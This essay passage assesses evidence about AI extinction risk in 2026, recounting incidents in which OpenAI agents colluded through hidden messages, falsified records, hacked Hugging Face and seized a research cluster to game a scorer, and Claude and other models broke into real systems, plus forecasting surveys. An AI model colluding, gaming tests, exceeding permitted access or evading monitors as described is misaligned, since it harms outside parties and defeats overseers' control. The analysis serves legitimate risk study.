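Three outsiders wrote the fullest account of the agents' behaviour, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI under control.

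Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI chose the period they would study, 26 June to 13 July, and could redact anything that wasn't already public. The agreement covered what the agents did and why, but not how training had produced the behaviour or how good the company's safeguards were. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They admit that they didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some of their drafting decisions, but they stand by the report's conclusions.

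The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them too long to read in the time available. They gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying, and the investigators can't rule out that it misled them. Their account of the main events is therefore more reliable than their counts of the agents' motives.

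In the ExploitGym test, each agent receives a piece of software with a known flaw and must exploit it to retrieve a secret piece of data. Perhaps 30–40% of the tasks are impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

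OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and meant each one to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to leave each other messages, and between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they could work out the right flag for any task without solving it. But some had read the research paper describing the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They began a large joint effort to fool the scorer, in which agents got past the barriers around them and falsified some records of their own actions. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

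They were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so any of them could have got full marks by submitting it, and the hacking did not raise their scores.

The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol sort the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 as wanting shared infrastructure or passwords, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. An agent could have several reasons, but for about 60% the main one was to understand the scorer. These are motives for passing a test, and power was useful to the agents only for that purpose.

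Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this seldom stopped them. One noted that the task was impossible and that its peers were already attacking, and concluded that it should continue. The investigators found one agent that refused to take part. Another vetoed a proposal to ask a researcher by email for access to data, because it regarded this as manipulating a person, and the agent that proposed it dropped the idea. No agent alerted a human, and only a handful considered it.

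Some agents also gave up their own chance of success to gather information for the others. One was reluctant to end its run with most of its computing budget left, but did so after others pressed it to. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised cooperation grew out of training some agents to work in teams. OpenAI also found that complicated forms of cheating had become more common during one of the training runs behind the research model that led the attack, and that training had reinforced them.

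Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. Those still running turned to OpenAI's network and had full control of a research cluster by 19 July, when a security alert exposed them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already missed several warnings or failed to act on them. Agents had begun leaving each other notes in May, and one team at OpenAI saw some of this that month. In early July the company rebuilt the system the agents were using, which erased their messages, but the people in charge didn't know how significant the messages were. The agents had a new message board running by 8 July.

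### Claude, Gemini and a model from Meta

Nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had entered real computer systems without permission. It added a fourth on 9 September. All four happened in hacking tests that the same outside partner had built. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

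In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library that programmers download code from. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used information that one of them leaked to get into a security company's database. While doing this, it repeatedly wrote that everything around it was simulated.

Anthropic at first accepted this explanation and told the public that the models had attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of the exercise. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims on the basis of what Claude wrote. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model that were shown the original evidence outside the task were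 much more likely to recognise a real system. Pursuing the task seems to have distorted how the model interpreted the evidence.

The other models behaved somewhat better. An unreleased one stopped as soon as it identified its target as real, though it carried on in most of the reruns. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

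Anthropic calls the two faults biased reasoning and recklessness, which means continuing a task even when this could do harm. It found no attempt to hide evidence, no cooperation between agents and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. Less reassuringly, when researchers questioned Mythos 5 afterwards, it admitted possible harm more readily if they told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

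The UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate case on 4 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model then took a series of unauthorised actions. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and the Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Meta and Google both confirmed that their models had entered real systems.

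Most of these models were working on hacking tasks when they attacked the wrong target, and Anthropic and OpenAI had switched off safeguards that normally block hacking. An agent given a hacking task is much more likely to break into a company than one given an ordinary task. But Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes milder misconduct, some of it during the company's everyday use of Claude. For example, the model submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, and got round restrictions on data that required a fee or special access. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the four break-ins.

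### Halfway to a takeover?

Cotra's reading of the Hugging Face incident was one of the most alarming. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 471*, quotes her as writing that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The percentage is her estimate of how far AI agents had moved towards a takeover, rather than the probability of one. She measured from the reward hacking known six months earlier, when a single agent might edit a test so that its faulty program passed, to agents that take over an AI company and then the world. Hundreds of agents cooperating for days on a plan to deceive a scorer seemed to her to be more than halfway along.

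She knows the transcripts better than almost anyone, and the change in half a year was large. But nobody knows how far away a takeover is, so nobody can place the halfway point with much confidence. The second half may also be harder. The agents at OpenAI wanted something that a takeover wouldn't have helped them get, and they made little effort to hide from people. Agents that wanted to control a company would have to keep up a deception for months while its staff were looking for them.

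Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was most worried by the agents' cooperation and willingness to sacrifice their own chances. He thinks AI systems are better than humans at coordinating, and he became much more worried that people would lose a conflict with machines. The agents' teamwork was impressive but messy. OpenAI describes agents blocking each other's work and ignoring requests to pause. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, so their cooperation doesn't show that AIs built by rival companies would work together.

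Even so, it weakens one reason for hope, Leonard Dung's suggestion that many superhuman AIs with different goals might prevent each other from taking over. At OpenAI, agents with different tasks quickly began working together, and none reported the others. Companies that plan to use copies of a model to police each other should take this seriously.

The economist Joshua Gans had been an optimist who argued that society should wait for evidence of serious harm before slowing AI down, and then act on it. In *It's worse*, Gans (2026) writes that after reading the investigators' report he thinks that moment has come, much sooner than he had imagined. He had said beforehand what sort of evidence would change his mind, and he changed it when he saw that evidence, which most participants in this debate have not done. But he was asking when AI becomes dangerous enough to justify intervention, and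 someone could agree with his answer and still think that superintelligence probably wouldn't kill everyone.

### "Agents do not die"

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described three secret "AI civilizations" that rose and fell at OpenAI in a very popular account of the incident. The neuroscientist Anil Seth objected that agents don't feel excitement, want things or die. He thinks such language distracts people from OpenAI's lax precautions, leads them to misunderstand why the agents acted as they did, and encourages calls to give AI rights. Marcus (2026) reprints and endorses Seth's argument in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*.

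He is right that the agents' words are poor evidence of feelings. The agents learned to write from human text, so one that finds a message board may write "OH MY GOD!" whether or not it experiences anything. Words like "sacrifice" also suggest a nobler motive than the transcripts support. Some agents that gave up their runs already believed the scorer would disqualify them, so they thought they had little to lose.

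The doom argument doesn't depend on machines having feelings, since Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI "wants" things only in the sense in which a chess program wants to win. In the argument that Marcus reprints, Seth compares an agent following its code to water running downhill. But no programmer wrote code telling the agents to attack Hugging Face, and the comparison is less comforting than Seth intends, because water can break through a cracked dam and endanger the people below without wanting anything.

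### Was it just bad containment?

Other critics blame OpenAI. Casper, a researcher quoted in Scientific American, said the test didn't seem particularly well isolated or well monitored. Another, Saxe, thought the company should have cut the test off from the outside world, though he acknowledged he didn't know the details of its setup. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that the real lesson is how self-serving hype steers regulators towards the wrong remedies. She published her essay in July, a month before the investigators released their findings.

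In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, Higgins (2026) knew of those findings and still thinks the reaction was overblown. He argues that OpenAI hadn't properly restricted its agents, which then followed a logical path to an outside server. He also points out that the investigators weren't allowed to examine the safeguards, which is a serious gap in their report. But he goes too far in saying that the agents were coordinating as OpenAI had instructed them to. OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and many of them wrote that the attack was out of bounds.

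Poor containment explains how the agents got out, but not why they attacked anyone. Agents with no motive to attack could have escaped without harming anyone. Cotra makes a similar point in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, where she calls it a "losing battle" to focus only on securing test environments. She says agents will be much more capable in six months and, if their motives are the same, will try just as hard to find holes in those environments.

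Containment still matters despite her reply. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if its test partner had cut off internet access as intended. Better precautions would have prevented most of the harm from present models. But Yudkowsky and Soares are concerned with an AI clever enough to defeat any precautions people can devise. Safety would then depend on what the AI was trying to do.

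### Which theory did better?

To weigh these incidents with a likelihood ratio, we ask how surprising each feature would be under each theory. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote in Fortune (2026) that AI developers had long expected something like this and that the best scientists still don't know how to prevent it. If both optimists and pessimists in the industry expected it, the mere fact that agents hacked a company does little to settle their dispute.

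The table compares the doom theory with the view of Barnett and his co-authors, who expect AI to cause real problems that developers then correct.

| What happened | Likely if the doom theory is right? | Likely if developers can find and fix problems? | How far it favours the doom theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents broke into real companies | Yes | Yes, at some point | Hardly at all |
| Agents tried to cheat on impossible tasks | Yes | Yes, since reward hacking is an old problem | Hardly at all |
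| Agents carried on after writing that the attack was out of bounds | Yes | Less so, because companies had already trained models to behave well | Somewhat |
| Agents gathered access and passwords for general use | Yes | Less so, though it could help them cheat | Somewhat |
| Agents gave up their own runs to help others | Unclear | Unclear, but training in teamwork may explain it | Hard to say |
| Agents seldom tried to deceive people | Only while AIs are fairly weak or clumsy | Yes | Slightly against it |

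The general search for access and passwords is the closest thing so far to a real example of instrumental convergence. The agents had different programs to break into, but many of them went after the same means. OpenAI writes that some stopped reasoning about their own task and pursued whatever might be useful to the group. However, the thesis concerns agents with very different final goals. These agents all wanted to get past what they thought was the same scorer, so they could be expected to look for the same tools. Agents with unrelated tasks, such as accounting, bridge design and translation, would have been a much better test.

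The agents' behavior toward people is slight evidence against Yudkowsky's forecast. He sketches AI development in stages, and in a later stage AIs hide their goals from their trainers. These agents worked hard to deceive an automated scorer, yet they discussed the plan openly in reasoning that OpenAI could read. A defender could reply that they belong to one of the earlier stages. That may be true, but then the incident is not evidence that the later stage will come.

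How much anyone should change their mind depends on which rival theory they believed before. Suppose a woman gives the doom theory a 10% chance and each of two rivals 45%. The first rival is that present training already makes AI reliably decent, and the second is that AI will misbehave but developers will correct it in time. She thinks incidents like those of 2026 were 80% likely under the doom theory, 10% likely if training already works, and 60% likely if developers are still correcting mistakes. These figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact values.

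| Theory | Before | Probability of the incidents | Before × probability | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doom | 10% | 80% | 0.080 | 20% |
| Training already works | 45% | 10% | 0.045 | 11% |
| Developers correct AI in time | 45% | 60% | 0.270 | 68% |

The probability of the doom theory doubles, which is a substantial change. But the complacent view loses the most probability, and most of that goes to the theory that developers will muddle through. The likelihood ratio between the doom theory and the muddle-through theory is only 0.8 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.3. Someone who had always expected accidents along the way can therefore read all about the Hugging Face incident and change their estimate very little.

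### A billion users

More than a billion people use AI, and nobody has reported a system that tried on its own initiative to kill large numbers of people. It would be odd to count a few hundred rogue agents and ignore this ordinary use.

But the weight of this evidence depends on what the AIs could have done. A chatbot helping with homework has no realistic means of killing anyone, so we should expect it not to try, whatever its goals are. Yudkowsky and Soares never predicted that AIs this weak would attempt mass murder. The absence of such attempts therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and another billion uneventful conversations would hardly change that.

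Everyday use is better evidence about lesser harms. Agents now handle people's files, email and money, which gives them many chances to steal or sabotage. If they were generally hostile or indifferent to the people they work for, we would expect much more trouble than people have reported, unless the agents were holding back until they were stronger. But an agent clumsy enough to leave its plans in plain view for days doesn't seem capable of that much patience. The good record is therefore evidence against the idea that current models are secretly hostile, but weaker evidence against the idea that their good behaviour will fail in situations far from their training.

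The apparent danger in Anthropic's records depends heavily on which transcripts one counts. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from its tests, training and other work and found four incidents of this severity, or one in every 120 million. But only 9.2 million of those transcripts showed possible signs of internet access. The first three incidents came from a scan of about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which Anthropic thought Claude might have reached the internet, a rate of one in every 47,000. A company that ran a million such tests with the same mistake could expect about 21 incidents.

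Barnett and his co-authors predict that developers will find problems and fix them, so how companies responded to these incidents is also evidence. OpenAI isolated the research model, delayed training runs for its most advanced models, and put stricter barriers and more monitoring around its agents. Anthropic simulated the situation in which Mythos 5 had misbehaved. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 misbehaved about 30% of the time. Anthropic also found that biased reasoning had generally become less common from one released model to the next, possibly because of changes in training.

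This is real progress, and the optimists predicted it. But a model that does serious harm in 30% of runs isn't safe, even if those runs were simulated and the model may have recognised that. The new models took harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world.

The companies also found these problems late. Anthropic's pre-release checks hadn't shown that misconduct this serious was possible. One of its new monitoring systems, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. Other safeguards would have blocked the incident. OpenAI's first repair, in early July, held the agents back for only a few days. Such delays are tolerable while the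 worst result is a break-in at another technology company, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that with superintelligence, developers wouldn't get a second try.

### Safe because it is weak

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that catastrophic harm from misaligned models is unlikely. It claims that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that hidden, severe misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm if something went wrong.

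METR examined this case in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk as of July was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because the evidence about alignment training or safeguards persuaded them. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that a higher risk would have shown up. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose, based on examples it left out of the public version.

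The review was fairly light and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication but didn't, and it removed nothing. A reviewer anxious to please the company would be unlikely to have written these conclusions.

The reason current models are harmless matters for the forecast. If it is that they are well aligned, there is some reason to hope that more powerful models trained in similar ways will be harmless too. If it is that they couldn't do much damage even if they tried, their record is very weak evidence about superintelligence, because companies are working to make models more capable.

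METR's reviewers found the evidence of alignment inadequate. That is different from finding that the models are misaligned, so the review doesn't confirm the doom theory either.

Models' limited abilities may not keep the risk low for long. In November, METR again agreed, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its case for low risk, that abilities and behaviour might change suddenly as models grow.

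Later reviews could therefore provide a test that the incidents of 2026 can't. Suppose outside reviewers with full access judged a model capable of causing a catastrophe, but still found the risk low because it kept behaving well in situations far from its training, including ones it didn't recognise as tests. That would be strong evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that developers can't control what such systems pursue. If reviewers instead kept finding models safe only because they were weak, people would have to decide without that evidence whether to use the first model that wasn't weak.

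## How forecasters and experts have judged the risk

Since 2022, researchers have asked AI safety specialists, thousands of other AI researchers and superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts) about the risk of AI catastrophe. Their median estimates for extinction, or something close to it, range from about 0.1% to 25%. Even the highest is far below the near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares.

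### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute studies how people make predictions and how to improve them. From June to October 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts estimated the chance of disasters involving AI, nuclear weapons and disease. The institute also offered money for arguments that persuaded other participants.

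The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, according to Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. For an AI catastrophe, meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 12% and 2.13%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds over months of discussion, even among the most active participants. Some participants later blamed the format. One recalled that written feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time the details had faded from memory.

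Tournament participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for disease and nuclear war, so part of the gap may reflect a general pessimism about how dangerous the world is. Yudkowsky and Soares don't fit that pattern, since they say they worry somewhat less than most people about nuclear war.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since scored 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, including four on AI progress. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to the actual outcome of those four.

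| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so more. They had expected the Olympiad gold in 2035 and the experts in 2030.

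The superforecasters' caution served them better on green technology, where both groups were too optimistic. Experts predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024. Superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. A forecaster who always expects slow change will do well on most technologies but badly on one that advances unusually fast.

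When the institute compared individuals, it found almost no correlation between their accuracy on the short-range questions and their estimates of long-term risk. The AI questions also measured how capable AI would become, not how dangerous. The short-range results therefore give little reason to trust the experts' 3% over the superforecasters' 0.38%.

### Eight weeks with the other side

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and much more conversation. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited 11 concerned participants, all AI safety researchers or generalists who knew the subject. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone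 from the other camp and tried to summarise that person's view.

Their main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants.

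The sceptics had little to do with even that small change. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4. Like Soares's more hopeful revisions, their revisions were about how people would respond, not about how deadly superintelligence would be.

Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that misunderstanding explains the deadlock between the concerned and sceptical groups, because each could state most of the other's best arguments. But a reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics left out the first argument on the concerned group's list, that humanity survives only if many things go right. The sceptics' list of their own arguments began with the reverse, that extinction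 happens only if many things go wrong. Multi-step estimates of doom depend heavily on which of these is correct, so the omission may matter more than the researchers allow.

### Looking for a crux

The organisers also wanted to find cruxes, questions whose answers would move the two camps towards each other. Participants and staff came up with about 250, and the group made quick forecasts on the 33 most promising. For each, people estimated how likely a yes answer was and what they would then believe about existential catastrophe.

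One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to real demonstrations, so a yes would worry them. The concerned group would be reassured if 2030 arrived without these abilities appearing. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of roughly 5%.

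Part of the reason is arithmetic. A forecaster's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance, she can't also see a 20% chance of learning something that would raise it to 1%, because that alone would make her present estimate 0.2%. She can give that discovery at most a 10% chance. So the small expected change shows only that sceptics don't expect to see alarming evidence, and they might still change their minds if they saw it.

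The incidents of 2026 may or may not count under the exact terms of the METR question, but they were much closer to what the sceptics had asked for than anything the sceptics had seen by 2023. It would be useful to know what those 11 people think now.

The camps disagreed less on some questions than on their headline figures. Both thought there was about a 90% chance that, by 2100, AI would be better than people at thinking in more than 95% of economically important fields. But they disagreed about what would come next. The median concerned participant expected that in 2045 AI would replace humans as the main force deciding the future, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

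The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people very unhappy within the next thousand years, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. These outcomes are much broader than extinction. Still, the sceptics' 0.12% is low partly because it only covers the years to 2100, while Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis has no deadline. A sceptic who expects superintelligence in the 2300s could give a tiny probability of doom this century but a large probability of doom once somebody builds it.

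Rosenberg and colleagues found that these forecasts reflected two ways of approaching the future. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group thought of the many large mammals that died out when humans arrived, and gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments.

One reader of the institute's summary suggested that anyone who predicts a break with precedent has to rely on theory, since no precedent supports the prediction. Another agreed that this was probably the explanation but still sided with the sceptics. This reader argued that failing to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records is a very strong sign that an elaborate argument isn't good enough, especially when its supporters would be among the most important people in history if it were true. Superforecasters have since done so badly on AI progress that the sceptics' records are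 less impressive now than they were in 2023. But the sceptics' disagreement is still evidence, because they read the arguments at length and had little to lose by accepting them.

### How the wording changes the answer

The largest survey of AI researchers comes from AI Impacts, a group that studies the long-term effects of AI. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues reported answers from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. They randomly assigned respondents to one of several versions of the question about extinction.

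Respondents to one version estimated how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their median answer was 5%. Respondents to another version estimated how likely this was to happen because people couldn't control advanced AI, and their median answer was 10%. These answers are inconsistent, since losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause these outcomes. Describing a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

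Answers about dates depended even more on the wording. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every *task* by 2047, but a 50% chance that every *occupation* would be automatable only by 2116, although an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

Wording can therefore double an answer or move a predicted date by 69 years, but these effects are much too small to hide widespread agreement with Yudkowsky and Soares. Depending on the version of the question, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, so many AI researchers take the danger seriously while rejecting near-certainty.

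The effect was far bigger in a survey of the public run alongside the 2022 tournament. People's estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of about a million when the institute asked for odds, such as one in a thousand, instead of percentages. A commenter on the institute's announcement asked whether the format had also shaped the experts' figures. An employee replied that experts and superforecasters would probably be less susceptible, because experts had already formed opinions and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. That seems likely, but an effect a thousand times weaker would still change estimates by a factor of about a thousand.

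### The expert panel in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now puts questions to a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked them how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive died within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives separate answers for slow and rapid progress in AI up to 2030. AI remains a capable assistant in the slow case, but can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks in the rapid one.

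In September the Forecasting Research Institute also began publishing forecasts by AI models. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares the median forecast of four leading models with the experts' overall forecast.

| Median probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, no condition | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
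| Experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models, no condition | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The rapid scenario is the closest these surveys come to the condition in Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis, though AI that matches the best humans falls short of what the two mean by superintelligence. Even in that scenario, the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by the end of the century, and extinction can be no more likely than that.

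The same experts gave a 62% chance that, by 2050, AI would cause a smaller disaster, one that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. Some forecasters expected such disasters to serve as warnings and lead to protective rules before anything killed hundreds of millions of people. This view that society will muddle through would be wrong if the first serious warning came from an AI that nobody could stop.

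Earlier in the spring, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters to place AI's effect by 2040 on a ten-level scale, on which electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average expert's forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the average superforecaster's from 7.50 to 7.89. Superforecasters now expect some milestones sooner than experts do. For example, they expect AI to succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks by 2028, while experts expect this by 2030.

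All these experts answered before agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face in July. The AI models gave higher figures on 10 September, but they are different forecasters, so the difference doesn't show that the summer's incidents made anyone more worried. The models also search the web before they answer, so they may have seen the experts' figures. Their forecasts for 2050 range from 1.5% (Claude Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra).

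The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) reruns the AI forecasts every week, so it could show later changes. The institute would have to ask the same human experts the same question again to learn how much the summer's events changed their views.

### Famous numbers from late 2026

Some people have become much more alarmed, or at least more public about their concern. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, who had long expected smoother progress than Yudkowsky did, as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Christiano gave no figure there, but others did.

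Evan Hubinger of Anthropic posted on 9 September that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade (reproduced in Marcus, 2026, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*). He was supporting Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from the company. In November Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, said there was "maybe 20%" chance that within a year misaligned AI would stop people from going about life normally, because they were "dead or enslaved or because of collateral damage" such as a major war (quoted in Wennerberg, 2026, *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*).

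Scott Alexander gave figures of one in five and one in three in separate posts, and Pinker notes that Alexander attached no date to either figure.

| Who | Stated probability | Outcome | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Alexander | 20% to 33% | AI wipes out humanity | None | None stated |
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None stated |
| Buck Shlegeris | About 20% | Misaligned AI kills, enslaves or seriously disrupts the lives of ordinary people | One year | None stated |
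| Yudkowsky and Soares, in their book | "Will die" | Every human being dies | None | Somebody builds superintelligence with methods like today's |
| Median expert on the 2026 panel | 5% | AI kills over a tenth of humanity within five years | 2100 | None |

Shlegeris and Hubinger may not disagree at all, even though Shlegeris's estimate is about twice Hubinger's. Per year it is about twenty times as high, since Hubinger's 10% risk, spread evenly over a decade, is about 1% a year. But if only one in twenty of the disasters Shlegeris has in mind killed everybody, his estimate of the chance of extinction within the year would also be 1%.

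On most assumptions, Alexander disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about how dangerous superintelligence would be, and not just about whether people will stop in time. Soares has put the probability of catastrophe above 95%, compared with Alexander's 20% to 33%. But the book's thesis is about what would happen if somebody built superintelligence, so comparing Alexander's estimate with it depends on how likely he thinks that is. Suppose he gave it an 80% chance and thought only superintelligence could wipe people out. His estimate would then imply a 25% to about 42% chance that superintelligence would be fatal if somebody built it. He would reach 95% only if he thought it no more than about 35% likely that anybody would build it.

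People who repeat these figures often get the details wrong. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger's post correctly but then describes it as a forecast for 2030, which shortens his ten-year timeframe to about four years. This error supports her warning against trusting such numbers.

Wennerberg believes that safety researchers are sincere but finds it strange that they discuss extinction in guarded, clinical language, when he would be out of his mind with fear if he believed the same. A calm tone is weak evidence of disbelief, though, since doctors also talk calmly about illnesses that frighten them. Actions are better evidence, but Hubinger's are ambiguous. He works at a company that builds the technology he fears, which could mean that he doesn't believe his figure or that he thinks he can lower the risk from inside.

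### Why these figures are hard to trust

Forecasters normally earn trust by making many predictions and checking how often they come true. Nobody can do this for human extinction, because we have only one history to observe and it isn't finished. Suppose we could watch twenty civilisations like ours until 2100, and all of them survived. The chance of this would be 0.97²⁰, or about 54%, if the tournament's AI experts were right to put the risk at 3%, and about 93% if the superforecasters were right to put it at 0.38%. The likelihood ratio is only 1.7, so even twenty complete histories would be weak evidence for the superforecasters' estimate over the experts'.

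Skill at forecasting other questions is weak evidence of skill at this one. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly by predicting political events up to two years ahead. A commenter on the tournament pointed out that some forecasting groups with outstanding recent records give higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. But there are only a few such groups, and many of their members may share a social circle with people who worry about AI.

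AI systems that make forecasts have the same problem. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to learn how quickly their performance drops on other kinds, including conditional forecasts such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The claim that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence is also a conditional forecast, and it is much stranger than the election example.

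It isn't clear who would count as an expert, either. Machine learning researchers know how training works, but whether an AI could kill everyone also depends on biology, logistics and war. Marcus argues that people at AI companies have no special knowledge of these subjects and underrate how hard it would be to wipe out humanity. A general or an epidemiologist might judge that difficulty better but know little about what a superintelligence could do. Anyone who gives a single probability of doom is therefore relying mostly on judgements outside their own field.

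People who take part in these studies also differ from those who don't. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many members of that movement consider AI a leading danger. Half the experts dropped out before the end, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Grace and colleagues received replies from only about 15% of the researchers they contacted for the AI Impacts survey, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply. The sceptics and concerned participants of 2023 were chosen because they disagreed, so their medians don't represent the views of any wider group.

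Even careful organisers can misreport forecasts, as the Forecasting Research Institute did in the first report on its standing panel. It had asked members to predict how the panel would later judge AI progress, but presented their answers as direct probabilities of that progress. Readers noticed, and a comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* thanks it for correcting the report.

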